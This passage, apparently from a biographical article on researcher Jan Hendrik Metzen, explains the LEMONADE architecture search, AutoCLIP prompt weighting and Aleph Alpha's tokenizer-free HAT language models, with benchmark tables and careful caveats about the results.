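$$N^w(x)=TN^{\tilde w}(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

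Suppose a unit outputs 3 and the next layer multiplies this by 0.5, giving 1.5. The algorithm adds a second unit, which outputs 7, and gives it a weight of 0 in the next layer. The result is still $0.5\cdot 3+0\cdot 7=1.5$. Further training can then change the 0 to a useful weight. Similarly, a newly inserted layer at first passes its input on unchanged, and a new shortcut between distant layers at first has no effect.

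Elsken and colleagues added three changes that shrink a network, because an algorithm that can only enlarge networks will never find small ones: removing a layer or shortcut, deleting a quarter or half of the filters in a layer, and replacing a convolution with one that needs less computation. A smaller network generally cannot reproduce its parent exactly, so the child keeps the weights of all unaffected layers and the algorithm briefly trains the others to match the parent's output. The child starts out slightly worse than its parent but far better than a network with random weights.

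LEMONADE keeps every network that no other network beats outright, a set known as the Pareto front. For example, a network with 200,000 weights and 6% error beats one with 250,000 weights and 7% error, so LEMONADE discards the second. It keeps a network with 50,000 weights and 9% error, which is less accurate than the first but smaller. The engineer chooses from the whole range at the end, and doesn't have to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a smaller network.

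The algorithm also saves time by treating size and accuracy differently. Counting weights takes almost no time, while measuring accuracy requires training. LEMONADE therefore looks at sizes first and favours those that are rare in the population. It picks a network $N$ as a parent with probability

$$p(N)=\frac{c}{d(N)}$$

where $d(N)$ measures how crowded the population is around networks of that size, and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If small networks are four times as rare as large ones, each small network is four times as likely to become a parent. The same rule then decides which of the many children are worth training.

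The main experiment started from four very simple networks, with error rates of 30 to 50%. It optimized for five goals at once: accuracy on CIFAR10, accuracy on CIFAR100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), few weights, few arithmetic operations and short running time. After five days on 16 graphics processors, or 80 GPU days, it had produced a front of about 300 networks. The search behind NASNet, one of the best-known automatic designs, had taken 2,000 GPU days.

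In another experiment, Elsken and colleagues made error and size the only goals and trained all the competing networks the same way. The table gives the networks' errors on CIFAR10.

| Number of weights | LEMONADE | Random search | NASNet | MobileNet V2 (hand-designed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 to 68,000 | 8.9% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| 180,000 to 232,000 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 850,000 to 1.2 million | 4.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
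| 2.0 to 3.4 million | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

LEMONADE was clearly ahead among small networks and about level with the best among large ones. The comparison with random search is the most informative, because random search tried the same number of networks for the same training time. LEMONADE beat it by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, a gain that came from evolution and inheritance together. Random search did at least as well as NASNet and MobileNet V2 in the two smallest size groups, probably because the versions of those two tested there were scaled down from larger designs. Part of LEMONADE's lead over them therefore comes from searching among small networks, regardless of the search method.

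The method did less well against the best published results for larger networks. With 4.7 million weights, it reached an error of 3.05% on CIFAR10, while NASNet reached 2.65% with 3.3 million. When the researchers used a building block found on CIFAR10 in an ImageNet network, the error was 28.3%, compared with 26% for NASNet. They attributed this to an untuned training procedure on a single graphics processor, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

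*Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019) also applied LEMONADE to the design of networks meant to be accurate, efficient to run and tolerant of hardware errors.

### Benchmarks, workshops and harder tasks

Metzen also worked on the comparison problem as an organiser. With Hutter and others, he ran workshops on architecture search at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020 and 2021. The field had "a bit of a history of closed source and competition", according to the abstract of the first workshop, ICLR's *Neural Architecture Search*. In *CFP*, the call for papers, Hutter (2020) asked entrants to state which items of a best-practice checklist they had met, and promised to consider published code when choosing papers. The event was small, and the organisers accepted 16 of the 19 submissions, according to ICLR's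 *about us* page.

ICLR's *Workshop on Neural Architecture Search* reports a large increase in "tabular benchmarks" by the second workshop, on 7 May 2021. These are tables of training results for a whole search space, so researchers can look up a design's performance instead of training it. This allowed groups without industrial computing budgets to run thorough experiments. Both workshops were part of a wider trend, and there is no evidence of how much of this improvement they caused.

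Metzen later served the broader field of automated machine learning as a senior area chair, one of the people who oversee paper reviews, at the AutoML conference at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in July 2022. ICLR named him an outstanding reviewer in 2021 and a highlighted reviewer in 2022.

The first survey had recommended looking beyond image classification. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (Elsken, Zela and colleagues, 2022) reviewed later work on dense prediction, which means producing an output for every pixel or region, as in the segmentation of street scenes. Metzen and Hutter were again among the authors, as was Thomas Brox. A Cityscapes image has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, about 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR10 image, so networks need more memory and longer training. Labelling every pixel by hand is also laborious, which keeps the data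 sets small.

One early search took 2,600 GPU days, even though it covered only a single component of a segmentation network. By 2022, 11 of the 13 segmentation methods in the survey needed fewer than 56 GPU days, mostly because candidate designs now shared weights.

Searching for one component at a time can produce parts that work poorly together. In object detection, one search had found a better "backbone", the part that extracts features from the image, and another had found a better way of combining features at different scales. Each improved on the standard part it replaced, but when other researchers used both, the detector performed worse than with the new combining part and the old backbone. Searching for all the parts jointly avoids this but takes more computation, so some methods first discard unpromising options in a trial search that needs little computation.

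### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since taken over some of the designer's work. Older methods needed an expert to build a new search space for every task. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) instead have a language model write a first network and mark the parts that could be exchanged. A conventional algorithm then searches the combinations. All five language models they tried could design a good first network, but the weaker ones had trouble building a usable search space.

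*LLM-NAS* (2025) reports that a language model searching by itself tends to keep proposing similar designs. Its method divides the search space by complexity and makes the model explore every division. Together with a way of scoring designs without training them, this cut search time from days to minutes.

Researchers also use architecture search to fit small language models onto phones and other devices. *LLMForge* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that, like LEMONADE, keeps every design that no other design beats outright. However, *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) lists prohibitive cost and limited interpretability among the problems with using architecture search for language models. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter had made a similar complaint about the lack of insight seven years earlier.

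### AutoCLIP: adjusting the prompts to the image

Metzen's last notable automation work at Bosch changed how a network is used, not the network itself. A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared directly, so it can classify images without task-specific training. This is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a car" and "a photo of a truck", and the model picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. Using several templates per class ("a drawing of a car", "a tattoo of a car") improves results, and the usual method averages over them.

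But a template about photos is a poor guide to a drawing. Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi (2023), in *AutoCLIP*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one and set the weights afresh for every image. The score of class $j$ is

$$s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the similarity between the image and template $i$ filled in with class $j$, and the $K$ weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the image is a drawing of a car. The photo template gives 0.20 for "car" and 0.26 for "truck", and the drawing template gives 0.30 and 0.26. Equal weights lead to 0.25 for "car" and 0.26 for "truck", which is wrong. The drawing template fits the image better overall, so AutoCLIP raises its weight to about 0.72 and lowers the other to 0.28. Now "car" scores 0.27 and wins.

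To find the weights, AutoCLIP starts with equal ones and takes a single step in the direction that most increases

$$\log\sum_j\exp(s_j)$$

This is a smooth substitute for the highest class score, in which every class counts but the best-matching ones count most. Metzen and his colleagues set the step size so that the entropy of the weights, a measure of spread he had used in his robot experiments, would fall to 85% of its maximum. They used that figure for all data sets because zero-shot classification leaves no labelled images for tuning it. They later found that 70% would have been better on average.

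AutoCLIP was better than the plain average in 840 of 990 combinations of model, data set and templates. The average gain was 0.45 percentage points, and the largest were about 3. The gain was greater with more templates, rising from 0.06 points with 4 to 0.57 with 200. Accuracy improved most on pictures of cats and dogs, by 1.15 points, but fell by 0.24 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Metzen and colleagues suspect that CLIP's description of satellite images is too poor to show which template fits.

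These gains are small, but AutoCLIP adds little computing time. In one test, classifying an image took about 14.2 milliseconds with it and 12.7 without. An earlier method that tunes the prompts themselves has to process 64 versions of each image, which Metzen and colleagues estimate would take close to a second. The benefit seems to shrink as models get better. CoCa, one of the stronger models in the test, gained only 0.19 points on average, and on artificially corrupted photographs the two largest models for which they report results did slightly worse with AutoCLIP than without it.

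## Language models at Aleph Alpha since 2024

Metzen left Bosch in August 2024 and joined Aleph Alpha, a language-model company in Heidelberg. His online résumé, as archived in October 2025, lists him as a Senior AI Researcher in the Foundation Models team, working on pretraining and optimization. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and optimization is the procedure that adjusts its weights. He mentions work on new methods for training large models efficiently and on a "tokenizer-free" design, the hierarchical autoregressive transformer (HAT).

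### What a tokenizer does

A language model computes with numbers, so a fixed procedure, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens and gives each one a number. Most models use pieces of words as tokens, because single letters would make the sequences very long, and whole words would need a huge vocabulary that would still lack new words. The usual method starts from single bytes (a plain letter is one byte), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new unit. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a unit, and a later round may join it with "e" to form "the". This continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers want.

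The model then looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers, or vector, for every entry in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model by Meta with 8 billion weights, that table alone has

$$128{,}256\cdot 4{,}096=525{,}336{,}576$$

weights. A second table of the same size turns the model's results back into tokens, and the two together make up 13% of the model.

Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) list several drawbacks of tokenizers besides size in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*. Designers fix the tokenizer before the model's training starts, so it suits whatever text they had at hand. A tokenizer made for English breaks German into small fragments. On one set of exam questions, a Llama 3.1 token covers an average of 4.28 bytes in English but only 3.33 in German, even though German words are longer. A one-letter spelling mistake can also produce a completely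 different series of tokens. Token numbers are arbitrary, so the model has to learn from examples that "car", which might be token 7063, is related to "cars", which might be token 51808.

These are practical problems for Aleph Alpha, a German company that adapts models to its customers' languages and jargon. In a January 2025 press release, the company presented tokenizer-free models as part of PhariaAI, its product for industry and government.

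### From bytes to words and back

Pit Neitemeier, Björn Deiseroth, Constantin Eichenberg and Lukas Balles published the original HAT design without Metzen. A small network, the encoder, condenses the bytes of each word into one vector, so the 14 bytes of "Der Hund bellt" ("The dog barks") become three vectors. The backbone, a much larger network, uses the sequence of word vectors to compute a new vector that predicts the next word. Another small network, the decoder, spells that word out byte by byte until it produces an end marker. To continue "Der Hund" with "bellt", the backbone runs once and the decoder runs once for each letter. The finished word then goes back into the encoder, and the cycle repeats.

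Write $w_i$ for the bytes of word $i$, and $E$, $B$ and $D$ for the encoder, backbone and decoder. Then

$$e_i=E(w_i),\qquad p_i=B(e_1,\dots,e_i)$$

and the decoder computes the probability of each possible next byte as

$$D(p_i,\ \text{the bytes of } w_{i+1}\text{ so far})$$

All three parts are transformers, the standard type of network for language models, and they are trained together. Only the rule for splitting text into words is fixed. The original version split text at spaces.

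The design saves computation because the backbone runs once per word instead of once per token, and the English training text contained about 69 words for every 100 tokens. The encoder and decoder process every byte, but they are small. In an experiment with models of about 3 billion weights, the two together used roughly as much computation as the output table of an ordinary model. The backbone can therefore be about 1.45 times as large for the same total computation, since $0.69\cdot 1.45\approx 1$.

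Neitemeier and colleagues compared HAT with ordinary models at sizes up to 7 billion weights, using the same data and equal computing budgets. HAT matched the ordinary models on standard tasks. When the researchers continued training on German, which was new to both kinds of model, HAT trained almost twice as fast, became better at German and forgot less of what it had learned before. The ordinary model's tokenizer was built from English text only, which is close to the worst case for learning German. Anyone who adapts an English model has the same problem, but a tokenizer built for both languages would probably have narrowed the gap.

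Reviewers of the 2025 paper noted that cutting text by a rule is itself a kind of tokenization. Aleph Alpha Research agreed in principle in a follow-up, *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), but argued that the difference matters in practice. A tokenizer-based model needs a table row for every unit. Covering every possible three-byte chunk would take $256^3$ rows, or about 16.8 million, some 130 times the size of Llama's vocabulary. HAT still splits text by a rule, so "tokenizer-free" is a loose description, but it has no fixed vocabulary and needs no such table. It computes each word's vector from the word's bytes, so "car" and "cars" can start out with similar vectors.

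### Metzen's part in the 2026 models

The follow-up appeared in March 2026. Its appendix lists Metzen among five contributors to the architecture and marks him as one of four core contributors, who spent more than half of their project time on that work. The other three, Balles, Eichenberg and Neitemeier, are all from the original team. The names are in alphabetical order, and the appendix does not list who came up with which change.

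The encoder now looks back over up to 768 bytes, across word boundaries, instead of seeing one word at a time. The decoder now uses the backbone's prediction in each of its four layers rather than receiving it only once at the start. A new splitting rule also handles languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, and splits programmers' compounds like "FooBar" in two.

Aleph Alpha trained one model with 7 billion weights from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words, about a third of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1. It made two others by converting Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The researchers removed Llama's two tables, kept the backbone and attached an untrained encoder and decoder. They froze the backbone for the first 2,000 training steps so that the new parts could learn to work with it, then trained everything together, with the backbone changing at a tenth of the speed. Like the child networks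 in Metzen's earlier LEMONADE algorithm, the converted models started with most of their training already done. The smaller converted model needed about 154 billion words in all, about 4% of the text used for the model trained from scratch. It also has 10% fewer weights than Llama 3.1 8B, because the encoder and decoder are much smaller than the tables they replaced.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before any training to follow instructions. The last column shows how many bytes the backbone covers per step, where a step is one word for HAT and one token for Llama.

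| Test | HAT from scratch | Converted Llama 8B | Original Llama 3.1 8B | Bytes per step, HAT / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU), English | 66.5 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 5.18 / 4.28 |
| Exam questions, German | 61.8 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 6.03 / 3.33 |
| Harder school science (ARC), English | 63.5 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 5.51 / 4.92 |
| Harder school science, German | 59.1 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 6.57 / 3.68 |
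| Trivia, English | 64.7 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 5.37 / 4.24 |
| School maths, English | 61.2 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 4.55 / 3.39 |

HAT compresses text more than Llama does, so its backbone needs about 45% fewer steps to process the same German exam questions and 17% fewer for the English ones.

The gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to the architecture. The converted model had extra training on selected text, including German, and the paper reports no test in which the original Llama received the same training with its tokenizer left in place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the text. The model trained from scratch also learned from different data than Llama did. The 2025 experiments are better evidence about the architecture because they used equal data and equal computation, and they found that HAT performed about as well as ordinary models on standard tasks. Llama 3.1 dates from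 2024, so these results do not show that HAT is among the strongest models of 2026.

Aleph Alpha then trained the models to follow instructions, using about 2 million examples. Many of the German examples were synthetic. The researchers found that translating only the question and having a model answer it in German worked much better than translating both question and answer.

After this stage, the converted 8B model was behind Meta's own instruction-trained version on six of eight English knowledge tests, and far behind on trivia (41.4% against 65.5%). It stayed ahead on German school science. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it won 71% of the English comparisons with Meta's version and 74% of the German ones. However, MT-Bench uses language models as judges, and they tend to favour long answers.

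Aleph Alpha calls the 70B model an experimental release. It scored lower than Meta's newer Llama 3.3 70B on the English exam questions (77.3% against 81.8%) and on graduate-level science (36.0% against 54.5%). It scored much higher on German school maths (63.0% against 13.9%), but that result looks wrong, because Meta's much smaller 8B model scored 45.9% on the same test. Llama 3.3 may have given its answers in a format that the scoring program did not recognise.

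### Speed, code and misspellings

When a server handles many requests at once, HAT is slower than an ordinary model that needs the same amount of computation, even though HAT takes fewer steps. An ordinary model produces one token per request at every step, so the requests can be processed together. With HAT, one request may be in the middle of a long word and need only the decoder, while another has just finished a word and needs the backbone. If the server waits until all requests reach the end of a word, responses are delayed. If it doesn't wait, the backbone processes few requests at a time and wastes capacity. The server also has to keep separate memories for bytes and words. In March 2026 Aleph Alpha was still working on this, and said its software was the fastest it knew of for such designs.

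Program code made up 18% of the training text and mathematics 5%, but Aleph Alpha did not optimize the models for either. It tested mathematics only with school-level word problems and left open whether the approach suits programming languages. Code is full of symbols and invented names, so good results on German prose are weak evidence of how well the approach handles it.

Neitemeier and colleagues reported that the original HAT was "significantly more robust" to altered input than ordinary models. The abstract of *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) repeats the claim for the new models, but none of the paper's benchmarks measures the effect of misspelled input. In the conclusion, Aleph Alpha's researchers rely on the earlier studies and call for more validation. Those studies used a different encoder and decoder, so their results may not carry over in full. Aleph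 Alpha also did not test the new models' robustness to changes chosen by an attacker, which Metzen had worked on at Bosch.

Aleph Alpha published the models with 200 snapshots from the training of the 7B model, which other researchers can use to study how its abilities develop. According to the model card for *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, the licence for the converted 8B family allows non-commercial research and educational use.

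### Kolibri, Cohere and Metzen's present post

Aleph Alpha's next large release was Kolibri, a model for German and English that came out on 3 October 2026 under a licence that also permits commercial use. The company trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland, as Kumar reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026) reports that the model has 78.1 billion weights but uses only 3.46 billion of them for each token, because each layer of specialised subnetworks uses 6 out of 384, plus one that is always active. The article also gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so Kolibri almost certainly went back to a conventional tokenizer with a fixed vocabulary instead of HAT.

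Its tokens cover 4.90 bytes on average in German, compared with 4.35 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. On the German tests in the table, Llama's tokens covered about 3.5 bytes and HAT's words more than 6. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but a tokenizer designed with German in mind seems to close about half of the gap between Llama and HAT without HAT's complications. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), the model is not the best open-weight reasoning model, and its main attractions are its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

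Whether Metzen worked on Kolibri is unconfirmed, though pretraining language models was his job at the company as of October 2025.

On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and the Canadian language-model company Cohere announced a plan to combine, with governments and regulated industries as their main customers. Companies of the German retail group Schwarz committed 500 million euros in financing, according to Underside's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce a transatlantic sovereign AI alliance* (2026). The plan needed approval from shareholders and regulators, and it is unclear whether the deal has closed. Kolibri appeared under Aleph Alpha's name.

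Metzen's résumé of October 2025 is the latest known document that states his position. The March 2026 paper credits his work to Aleph Alpha Research, so he was probably still there that spring, though he may have left after doing the work and before the paper appeared.
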